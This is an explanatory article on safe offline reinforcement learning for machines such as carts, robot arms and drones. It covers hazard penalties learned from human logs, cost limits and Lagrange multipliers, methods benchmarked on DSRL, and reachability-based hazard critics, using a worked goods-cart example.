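# Safe offline reinforcement learning with hazard penalties learned from logged human actions

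## What does it mean to train a controller from recorded human actions with a hazard penalty?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller, the program that chooses what a machine does next, from a fixed set of recordings, without letting it experiment during training. The recordings often come from people who drive a vehicle, guide a robot arm or run a plant, or who supervise a machine and stop it when something looks wrong. When a state or an action is dangerous, or a model predicts that it is, the designers subtract a hazard penalty from the ordinary reward for completing the task. In many settings nobody has written down which states are dangerous, so the designers have to derive the penalty from what people did, avoided or interrupted in the same recordings.

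Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors with heavy machinery can do serious harm. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) name driving and health care as areas where collecting new experience is dangerous. They also note that when a machine is meant to take over from human operators, it is natural to record the work those operators already do.

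### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, for instance position, speed and load. An action $a$ is a command. After each action the world moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ scores the step with a number. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training a controller means finding a policy with a high expected discounted return:

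$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last time step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The objective is the return averaged over chance, so an action that risks a very bad outcome can still score higher than a safe one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an invented example of a drone that serves as an airborne radio station. Hovering in place gives returns between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10. Moving towards a cluster of users gives a mean of 10.5, but one of its eight outcomes is −10. A controller that maximises the mean will move unless the reward makes the bad outcome count for more.

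Most methods work through value functions. The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same quantity averaged over the policy's own choice of action. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

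This equation lets an algorithm learn from single steps. The dataset consists of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, which hold a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each tuple, the algorithm estimates both sides of the equation and moves its estimate of the left side slightly towards its estimate of the right side. The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, whether the actions came from one person, several people, or a mixture of people and software.

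In a human log, sensors and controls supply $s$, $a$ and $s'$ but seldom the reward $r$, so someone has to compute it afterwards. The hazard penalty is added at this step, either by subtracting it from $r$ or by treating it as a separate cost whose expected total the designers cap.

### Copying people and improving on them

The simplest way to use recorded actions is to copy them. Behaviour cloning does this with supervised learning, training the controller to predict the person's action from the state. It uses neither the reward nor the next state, so a hazard penalty has no effect on training, and any safety the controller has comes from the people it copies.

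Copying the demonstrators loses some of that safety. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem about a cloned policy that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the kind of states its demonstrators visited. Over $H$ steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, even if every recorded action was optimal. If the policy can instead gather new states by acting, and an expert labels the right action in each, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. For a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant. The gap arises because a small mistake can put the machine in a state that no demonstrator visited, where training guarantees nothing and more mistakes follow. This mismatch between the training data and the states the finished policy encounters is called distribution shift, and it also affects offline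 reinforcement learning.

Offline reinforcement learning adds the ability to tell good recorded actions from bad ones and to combine the good ones. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has experience with one soup of onions and meat and another of carrots and cucumbers. It could combine parts of that experience to make a soup with onions and carrots.

How much offline reinforcement learning improves on cloning depends on the quality of the recorded actions. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares cloning with implicit Q-learning, a common offline method, on data pooled from different robots. On one expert dataset they score almost the same, 63.31 and 63.39. On a dataset made up mostly of poor attempts, cloning scores 49.71 and implicit Q-learning 54.61. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning performs about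 as well as many popular offline methods on standard benchmarks, provided the policy can represent several distinct actions for one state. A policy that can't do this averages the actions, so if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it drives straight into the obstacle. Part of the advantage that older comparisons credited to reinforcement learning therefore probably came from using such limited policies for cloning. When the log comes from careful, skilled operators, cloning is the baseline to compare against, and it may be hard to beat.

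### Actions that nobody took

The step that lets a controller improve on its teachers also creates the main technical problem. To find the best policy, a standard algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over every possible action in the next state, including those no operator ever took there. The value estimates for those actions are extrapolations, and some are too high. The maximum selects these overestimates, and the error spreads to earlier states. For example, if an operator never steers within half a metre of a ledge, the log contains no record of what happens there, and an algorithm without a safeguard against this error may well assign a high value to using the ledge as a shortcut.

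An offline controller can't try the shortcut to find out whether it works, so its mistake goes uncorrected. Levine and colleagues describe experiments on a simulated running robot in which the policy's real performance first rose during training, then fell sharply as the value estimates went wrong. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so the cause was not ordinary overfitting.

The data support is the set of states and actions that a dataset covers. The standard way to handle gaps in this support is pessimism, in which the algorithm assigns low value to actions whose consequences are not in the data.

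- Batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum only over actions that resemble recorded ones.
- *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces a training term that pushes value estimates down for a broad sample of actions and up for recorded ones, with the aim of learning a lower bound on the true value.
- Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. It estimates what the better recorded actions are worth.
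- Some methods train several models of the machine's behaviour and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the reward.

With pessimism, according to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the recordings need to cover only the states and actions that the target policy would reach, whereas other approaches need coverage of all states and actions. But if too much pessimism forces a policy to match its operators' habits closely, the policy cannot do better than they did. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that nearly always moves left when the goal is to the right. A learner that has to reproduce those proportions never reaches the goal, while one that only has to choose among the recorded actions can.

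Pessimism can help keep a machine safe, but it does not replace a hazard penalty. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were constrained to stay within the data support over the long run. This keeps the machine safe if the recordings contain only safe states. However, pessimism lowers the value of unfamiliar states and actions, while a hazard penalty lowers the value of dangerous ones. Both steer the controller away from danger when the operators avoided it. But pessimism alone would not discourage a risky manoeuvre that operators performed every day, and it would discourage a harmless one that nobody happened to try.

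### Four kinds of human record

One kind of recorded evidence about danger is the full demonstration, in which a person performs a whole task so that a machine can learn it. It shows one acceptable way to do the task and, indirectly, what a careful person avoids. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather at speed. This rule is hard to write down, but it can be seen in how people drive. However, people also avoid actions for reasons other than danger. A driver may avoid a road because it is slow, and Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations. Recordings also often leave out failures, sometimes by design. *Leveraging VR Robot Games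 to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) describes a system that lets the user abort an attempt at any time and saves only successes, so it discards the aborted attempts, which may have been the ones that contained information about danger.

Logs of routine machine operation cover a large range of situations in which things mostly went well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that in such logs from communication networks, most actions are conservative, rewards may arrive late, and the rules that operators or controllers followed may have changed partway through. A rare action in the log could be a hazard that people avoided, a good idea that few people had, or a remnant of a retired procedure, and a near miss looks like any other step unless someone marked it.

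A takeover happens when a supervisor stops the machine or takes control. Unlike demonstrations and routine logs, it shows when a person was concerned, but the concern is not necessarily about danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot arm and found that they tended to step in when progress stalled, and that their corrections were often poor.

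Finally, a person can mark an entire recording as unsafe. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) calls these recordings non-preferred trajectories and defines them as ones that earn a high return but violate a safety constraint. It argues that labelling a whole trip is easier than assigning a cost to every step, and that some such recordings, such as those of vehicle accidents, accumulate without anyone setting out to collect them. The label is an explicit judgment that something was unsafe, but it doesn't identify where in the recording the violation occurred. If a driver runs one red light on an otherwise lawful trip, the whole trip is marked unsafe. An unmarked trip isn't necessarily safe either, since the large unlabelled collection in this setting contains both good and bad trips.

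### What the log has to keep

The tuple $(s,a,r,s')$ omits facts needed to interpret the log. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, recommend that intervention records separate the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed stretches, and include what triggered the takeover, the action the policy proposed, the action the machine executed, and the outcome. Without a field for who was in control, a human rescue counts as the machine's success. Recording the proposed action matters because a log of executed actions contains no trace of a bad move that a supervisor prevented.

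Recording who is in control can take little effort. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a robot hand takes over with a foot pedal, and the pedal's position labels each step as human or robot control.

The log must also record why each episode ended. In the surgical-robot experiments of *EndoRSI* (2026), a person labels each trial as a success, an ordinary failure or an emergency stop. The distinction matters because algorithms drop the future term from the target $y$ when an episode ends, which treats the future as worth zero. Suppose the designers give a reward of −1 per step to encourage speed. If the log stores an emergency stop as a plain ending, stopping can seem better than continuing because it avoids all the remaining negative rewards. Early endings also cause problems for copying. Li and colleagues point out that when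 supervisors cut recordings short for safety, the data include the actions just before the cut but not what would have followed. A cloned controller can repeat those actions and continue past the point where the supervisor ended the recording.

### A cart with two routes

Suppose a controller has to learn to drive a goods cart across a site from a log of many trips by human drivers. The short route earns a task reward of 10, but it runs beside a drop, and there is a 1% chance that the cart falls. The long route earns 8 and has no risk of a fall. Neither reward includes a penalty for falling.

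The cart takes the short route when it is trained on task reward alone. To make it account for falls, designers need to add a penalty and decide how large it should be. A penalty that is too small will not change the route, because falls are rare, while one that is too large will make the cart avoid any route with even a slight risk, including ones that people use with good reason.

They also need a way to recognise danger. No sensor on the cart measures it, so a model trained on the drivers' behaviour must determine where the penalty applies. The model can fail to flag the drop, or it can penalise a harmless stretch of the long route where a driver once stopped to take a phone call.

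The log may also contain too few falls to learn from. A modest log of short trips might contain one fall or none. If the drivers distrusted the drop and kept to the long route, the log contains neither falls nor short trips. Pessimism helps in that case because the short route is missing from the log, but it doesn't help when the log is full of short trips that all happened to end well.

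## How is a hazard penalty combined with the reward, and how large must it be?

Suppose for now that every recorded step carries a correct hazard label. For the goods cart, the label is a cost $c(s,a)$ that equals 1 when the cart falls and 0 otherwise. On other machines the cost can be a quantity, such as the torque on a motor. The simplest way to use it is to subtract a fixed multiple from the reward,

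$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

and to train on $\tilde r$ with any offline method. The controller then maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of the costs. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of task reward that cancels one unit of cost.

If we treat each cart trip as a single choice between two routes and ignore discounting, a 1% chance of a fall with penalty $\lambda$ lowers the short route's average reward from 10 to $10-0.01\lambda$. The long route earns 8, so it has the higher average only when $10-0.01\lambda<8$, or $\lambda>200$. A penalty of 100 is too small, even though it cancels the reward of ten short trips, because it lowers the short route's average only to 9 and the cart keeps using that route.

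In general, the safer of two options scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds the reward it gives up divided by the cost it avoids. Rarer hazards need larger penalties. With a 0.1% chance of a fall, the threshold for the cart rises to 2,000. The threshold also depends on the units of the reward, so designers who multiply every task reward by ten have to multiply the penalty by ten as well. They therefore have to set the penalty separately for each machine.

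### Limiting the cost instead of pricing it

The constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost apart from the reward and adds a cost limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le\kappa$$

Suppose the site's managers accept a fall on up to 0.2% of trips, so $\kappa=0.002$. If the cart takes the short route on a fraction $p$ of its trips, it falls on a fraction $0.01p$ of all trips and earns $8+2p$ per trip on average. The limit allows $p$ to be at most 0.2, so the best policy takes the short route on 20% of trips and earns 8.4 on average.

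With a fixed penalty, this policy can be optimal only if the penalty is exactly 200. Below 200, the cart always takes the short route and falls five times as often as the managers accept. Above 200, it always takes the long route and earns 8, leaving the permitted risk unused. At 200, both routes score 8, as does every mixture of them, so the score doesn't distinguish the right mixture from the others during training.

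Designers can fix the penalty for each fall, in which case the fall rate also depends on the rewards and risks of the available routes. Alternatively, they can set a limit on the fall rate and use training to find the penalty that meets it. Managers can usually defend an accident rate more easily than a figure for how many deliveries would justify one accident, which is a good reason to prefer the limit.

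The two approaches sometimes give the same result. If the limit is zero, any penalty above 200 gives the right policy. If the cart could also trade speed for safety in small steps, each penalty would lead to a different speed, and some penalty would lead to the speed that just meets the limit, though the designers would still have to find that penalty.

A cost limit also has a weakness, because it limits only the average cost. The 8.4 policy still allows one fall in every 500 trips. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of limit a soft constraint. A hard constraint rules out violations at every step. Methods for enforcing one often use a hazard critic, which estimates the worst future violation instead of the average total.

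### How training finds the price

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose size can change. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-\kappa\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

and $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. If a policy meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is $J(\pi)$ itself, at $\lambda=0$. Maximising over policies the minimum over $\lambda$ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

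Algorithms usually work in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given $\lambda$, then look for the $\lambda$ that makes this best score lowest. The two orders give the same answer if designers allow mixtures of policies and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. In the cart example, the best score is $10-0.008\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 200, from the short route, and $8+0.002\lambda$ above that, from the long route. The best score is lowest where the two lines meet, at $\lambda=200$. The score there is 8.4, which is also the return of the best constrained policy. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the permitted fall rate from 0.2% to 0.3% would raise the average reward by $200\times0.001=0.2$.

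During training, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(\hat C-\kappa)\}$$

Here $\hat C$ is an estimate of the current policy's cost, and $\nu$ is a small step size. The penalty $\lambda$ grows while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it. When $\lambda$ starts at zero, the cart takes the short route and $\lambda$ rises by $0.008\nu$ per update. Once $\lambda$ passes 200, the cart switches to the long route and $\lambda$ falls by $0.002\nu$ per update. $\lambda$ then hovers around 200, and its rises and falls balance when the cart chooses the short route in one update out of five. The average of these policies is the 20% mixture, although each policy uses only one route.

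This difference matters for what an algorithm returns at the end. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a scheme of this kind approaches the constrained optimum if it returns the average of all its policies. Their practical version returns only the last one, because storing them all would take too much memory. They also show how to fold the whole Lagrangian into a single reward for an ordinary offline algorithm:

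$$r'=r-\lambda\,\bigl(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\bigr)$$

The term $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ spreads the limit evenly over the steps, since its discounted sum over an endless episode is $\kappa$.

### Estimating the cost from a log

With a simulator, an algorithm can get $\hat C$ by running the policy and adding up the costs. With only a log, it has to estimate what a new policy would incur. The usual tool is a cost critic, a second value function that satisfies the same kind of equation as the first:

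$$Q_c(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

The cost critic can also be wrong about actions that nobody took. If it underestimates their cost while the reward critic overestimates their reward, the controller will treat them as both safe and high in reward. A second constraint that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy could help, but Xu and colleagues argue that the two constraints can contradict each other.

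Suppose half the trips in the cart's log use the short route. A policy that matches the log falls on 0.5% of trips, more than twice the limit, so a policy that meets the limit must use the short route less often than the log does. If the designers delete the short trips, both constraints hold, but the cart can no longer learn the short route and earns 8 instead of 8.4. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a dataset tempting when its behaviour policy earns more than the best safe policy could, and they point out that staying close to such data produces unsafe behaviour. Staying close to data from overcautious operators produces a safe controller that does too little.

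In their experiments, Xu and colleagues combined two existing offline methods with Lagrange multipliers. One combination had a multiplier for the cost limit and another for closeness to the data. The multipliers rose alternately as the algorithm tried to satisfy one constraint and then the other, and the task reward lost its influence on the policy.

### From intrinsic fear to Constraints Penalized Q-Learning

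A different approach changes the target from which the reward critic learns. It goes back to 2016, when Lipton and colleagues published *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Their controller learned by trial and error. Alongside its value function they trained a classifier, the fear model $F$, to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of steps. They then subtracted the prediction from the learning target:

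$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The curse in the title is that a controller that has learned to avoid catastrophes stops producing examples of them, gradually loses what it learned, and causes catastrophes again. The fear model keeps the old examples in use. This was an early form of the learned hazard penalty, but Lipton and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by hand, and the controller had to cause catastrophes before the fear model could learn to predict them.

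Constraints Penalized Q-Learning also alters the target, but it is built for a fixed log with labelled costs. It treats actions outside the data as if they were dangerous.

Before training the policy, Xu and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. This network compresses each recorded action, given its state, into a short numerical code and reconstructs the action from that code. Training brings the codes of recorded actions closer to a standard normal distribution. When the policy proposes an action whose code differs from that distribution by more than a threshold, the algorithm marks the action as outside the data.

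The cost critic then learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_c-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c)^2\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]$$

In the first term, $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c$ is the right side of the cost equation above, so this term fits the critic to the recorded costs. The second term raises the estimated cost of the marked actions, $\nu$. The algorithm increases the weight $\alpha$ until those estimates exceed 1.5 times the cost limit $l$, so every marked action counts as a violation.

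This deliberate distortion spills over to recorded actions near the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary Lagrangian did not work well with the distorted cost critic, so they use the critic only for a yes-or-no test inside the reward critic's target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\mathbb{1}\bigl(Q_c(s',a')\le l\bigr)\,Q_r(s',a')\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. If the next action's estimated cost exceeds the limit, its future value counts as zero. The policy maximises the reward critic's value multiplied by the same indicator.

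Zero is a pessimistic value only because the method assumes rewards are never negative. With a reward of −1 per step, failing the test would be valued above continuing, just as an emergency stop is when the log records it as an ordinary end of the episode. Designers who use negative rewards have to shift them first so that none is below zero.

The method also tests each action separately, so it cannot find the cart's best mixture of routes. At the fork, the short route fails the test because its expected cost is 0.01 and the limit is 0.002, so the cart always takes the long route. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's *estimated* cost ends up within the limit, but this protects the machine only if the estimate is not too low.

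The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with joint torque as the cost. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. The method met the cost limit and earned more reward than the Lagrangian combinations. Its cost sometimes fell well below the limit because the autoencoder had marked some recorded actions as outside the data.

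### The DSRL benchmark

Half-and-half mixtures of two policies are a narrow test. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader benchmark, DSRL, which most later work uses. It has 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety Gymnasium, where simple robots steer around hazards or run under a speed limit; 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes; and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

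Liu and colleagues collected the data from automated controllers, not human operators. They trained the controllers by trial and error in the simulators, using several safe-learning algorithms and many cost limits, and saved the trajectories. They then removed some trajectories with similar total reward and cost, leaving more than 75,000 that varied widely in both. The simulator supplied the cost of every step. The benchmark therefore tests how well an algorithm uses correct labels and varied data, and human logs seldom have either.

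The benchmark reports a policy's total cost $C_\pi$ as a multiple of the limit:

$$C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. A result of 1 or less meets the limit. The lowest and highest returns for the task set the reward scale. The following averages come from Liu and colleagues, who trained each method for three cost limits per task.

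| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all trajectories | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Cloning only trajectories within the limit | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-Learning | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
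| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

Only the filtered form of cloning stays within the limit on average in all three groups, and it needs no cost critic. Constraints Penalized Q-Learning does much worse than in its original tests. On one task, where a simulated car presses buttons, it incurs 12.51 times the permitted cost, while in MetaDrive it is safe because it achieves almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute these poor results to errors in the cost critic. A small bias in a value estimate rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning, but with a cost limit it can switch off the penalty or make nearly every action look forbidden.

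These averages can hide violations. If a policy's cost is twice the strictest limit and 0.4 times each of the other two limits, its average is 0.93, which counts as safe. The ratio also depends heavily on the limit. In a drone task from the same benchmark, Chemingui and colleagues report ratios of 18.18, 4.54 and 2.27 for training without a penalty under limits of 5, 20 and 40. All three correspond to a total cost of about 91.

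### Reweighting the log

COptiDICE, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids separate reward and cost critics. It estimates how much more or less often the best safe policy would visit each recorded state and action than the log does. If $w(s,a)$ is that ratio, the constrained problem becomes a question about weighted averages over the data $D$:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,c]\le(1-\gamma)\kappa$$

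Further conditions ensure that some real policy could produce the weighted visits. If the cart log is split evenly between the routes, the solution gives short trips a weight of 0.4 and long trips a weight of 1.6, which produces the mixture with 20% short trips. In principle, this resolves the conflict between meeting the limit and matching the log. In the benchmark, however, COptiDICE averages more than two and a half times the permitted cost in every group. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes these poor results to inaccurate estimates of the ratios.

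### Asking a transformer for a safe trajectory

The constrained decision transformer is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to predict the recorded action. Its inputs are the recent states and actions and, for each step, the reward and hazard penalty still to come in that trajectory. It uses no multiplier or critics. At run time, the designers enter the reward they want and the total penalty they will accept, and the network produces actions like those in recordings with similar totals. They can change the penalty limit without retraining.

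*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that conditioning a network on a desired reward and a cost limit treats the two numbers alike, although the reward is a target and the cost limit is a maximum. If the limit is 10, the network imitates trajectories with a cost of about 10, and the log may contain few of them. A trajectory with a cost of 4 is also acceptable, but its label doesn't match the requested 10. The designers may also request a combination of high reward and low cost that no logged trajectory achieved.

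To fix this, they discard every trajectory over the limit and add a constant to the cost labels of each remaining one so that it starts at the limit. With a limit of 10, the trajectory with a total cost of 4 now counts down from 10 to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. The network can then learn from all the safe trajectories what to do when the designers enter 10. The method meets the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks when results are averaged over three limits. Like filtered cloning, it discards any useful stretches of the unsafe trajectories. Its safety proof also assumes that the total error in predicted cost over an episode stays smaller than the margin the policy keeps below the limit, which is hard to ensure.

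Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the unsafe trajectories and bring the critics back. Their training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r]+\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c]$$

The first part favours copying the logged actions, and the other two push the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. At run time the transformer generates several actions, each for a different pair of reward and cost targets. The controller discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance and, from the rest, takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

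On a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, the transformer without critics had a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding only the reward critic during training raised the reward to 0.85 and the cost to 0.99, while adding only the cost critic lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. Using both critics in training, and again at run time to choose among proposals, gave a reward of 0.88 and a cost of 0.45. The two critics therefore worked better together than either did alone, and much of the gain came from using them at run time.

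Hu and colleagues' method is the only one of the nine they tested that stays within a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks. In the same experiments, the constrained decision transformer reached 2.73 times the limit on Safety Gymnasium, compared with 1.06 times in Liu and colleagues' tests, most of which used looser limits.

But for each method, Hu and colleagues report the configuration that earned the highest reward in the simulator among those that met the limit. A designer with only a log cannot make that selection. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are also still fixed penalties that someone has to tune. Another concern is that Hu and colleagues train two cost critics and use the lower estimate in the learning target. Taking the lower estimate is pessimistic for rewards but optimistic for costs, which is why Xu and colleagues avoided it.

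### Training for safety first

LexiSafe is named after lexicographic (dictionary) order, in which later letters matter only when earlier ones tie. Yang and colleagues update the policy first to reduce its cost and then to raise its reward, using implicit Q-learning for both. The reward update could undo the earlier safety gains, so they subtract $\lambda$ times the cost critic's estimate for each action and adjust $\lambda$ with the multiplier rule above.

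With only one kind of cost, the order affects how training proceeds more than which problem it solves. The second phase accepts any policy within the cost limit, so the ideal result for the cart is still the 8.4 mixture. A strict dictionary order would minimise falls first and earn 8. Yang and colleagues also suggest computing $\hat C$ from a random sample of the log. Without some correction, this estimate reflects the cost of the behaviour policy rather than the new one, so the multiplier may be adjusted wrongly.

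LexiSafe stays within the limit on all 12 benchmark tasks. It averages a reward of 0.79 on the five speed-limit tasks and 0.61 on the seven Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. LSPC-O, an earlier method that trains separate models for safety and reward, also stays within the limit on all 12 and averages rewards of 0.77 and 0.54.

The purpose of the ordering is clearer when there are several kinds of cost. In a MetaDrive task, Yang and colleagues put crashes first, speeding second and reward last, and the policy met each limit in that order. They compared this with implicit Q-learning on a fixed weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 for crashes. None of the weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes. The cart calculation would not predict this, because it assumes the learner knows the true risk of each route. When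 the critic's estimates are wrong, a larger weight also multiplies the errors. But the comparison covers only one task and one offline algorithm, so it is weak evidence against weighted sums in general.

### Fixed and adjustable penalties compared

Chemingui and colleagues choose $\lambda$ without estimating $\hat C$. They allow it only a few values, usually five between 0 and 5, and select among them with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and adjusts its choices according to the results. The algorithm favours the values of $\lambda$ that give the current policy the lowest combined score. While the policy exceeds the limit, large values give the lowest score, so the penalty increases. Between choices, an ordinary offline algorithm trains the policy for ten steps on the combined reward $r'$.

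This method met a strict limit of 5 on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, while eight other methods each failed to meet it on at least one. This method also met a limit of 10 on six of seven Safety Gymnasium tasks.

The range of allowed penalties matters a great deal. Chemingui and colleagues argue that any upper bound on $\lambda$ will do, because if some positive multiplier solves the problem, then $\lambda=1$ does too. This seems to be a mistake, since the cart's best score at $\lambda=1$ is 9.992, well above the minimum of 8.4, and the cart takes the short route every time. The upper bound also mattered in their own drone task, where the policy incurred 13.32 times the permitted cost with a maximum of 2 and 0.23 times with a maximum of 5.

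They also trained policies for that drone task with $\lambda$ held fixed at each of the five values. Under the limit of 5, the costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00 times the limit as $\lambda$ increased. The third value left the cost above the limit and the fourth removed it entirely, much as the cart switches routes at 200. A value between them might have come closer to the limit. The best safe fixed penalty earned a reward of 0.47, and the adjustable one earned 0.49. Under the looser limit of 40, the best safe fixed penalty earned 0.52 and used only 8% of the permitted cost, while the adjustable one earned 0.65 and used 85%. Adjusting the penalty therefore raised the reward only a little under the stricter limit and much more under the looser one.

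## How can a controller learn that a hazard can no longer be avoided?

So far, the goods cart's cost has been 1 when it falls and 0 at every other moment. Suppose the cart is heading straight for the edge of the drop at $v=2$ m/s, and its strongest braking is $b=1$ m/s². It needs $v^2/(2b)=2$ m to stop. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the edge, its cost is 0 but it is bound to fall, because full braking only slows it to 1 m/s by the time it reaches the edge.

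A fixed safety distance is a poor remedy because the cart needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s and 4.5 m from 3 m/s. A distance that protects a fast cart keeps a slow one away from places it could safely use. A cost critic does better, because it predicts future costs and can give a high value at 1.5 m. But it predicts the costs of one particular policy. If that policy never brakes, the critic also predicts a fall at 4 m, where braking would still save the cart. Distinguishing these two positions requires an estimate based on the best available actions from the current state onwards.

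### Feasible and infeasible states

Control engineers do this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a machine can stay out of danger indefinitely. They start with a function $h(s)$ that is zero or negative when a state is safe and positive when it violates the safety constraint. The worst-case violation value of a state $s$ is

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

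The maximum is the value at the worst moment of the trajectory that starts at $s$, and the minimum is that value under the policy that makes it lowest. If $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, at least one policy avoids every future violation and the state is feasible. Otherwise, every policy leads to a violation and the state is infeasible.

For the cart, let $h=-d$, where $d$ is the distance left before the edge, and imagine that the ground continues past it. Full braking then gives $V_h^*=v^2/(2b)-d$. At 2 m/s and 3 m from the edge, the value is −1, so the cart can stop a metre before the edge. At the same speed and 1.5 m from the edge, the value is 0.5, so the cart would stop half a metre past it.

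The matching value for actions, $Q_h^*(s,a)$, assumes that the machine takes action $a$ first and the safest actions afterwards. A hazard critic is a learned estimate of this value. Engineers have traditionally computed these values on a grid of states from a known model of the machine, but this becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With six state variables and 50 grid points for each, the grid has more than 15 billion cells.

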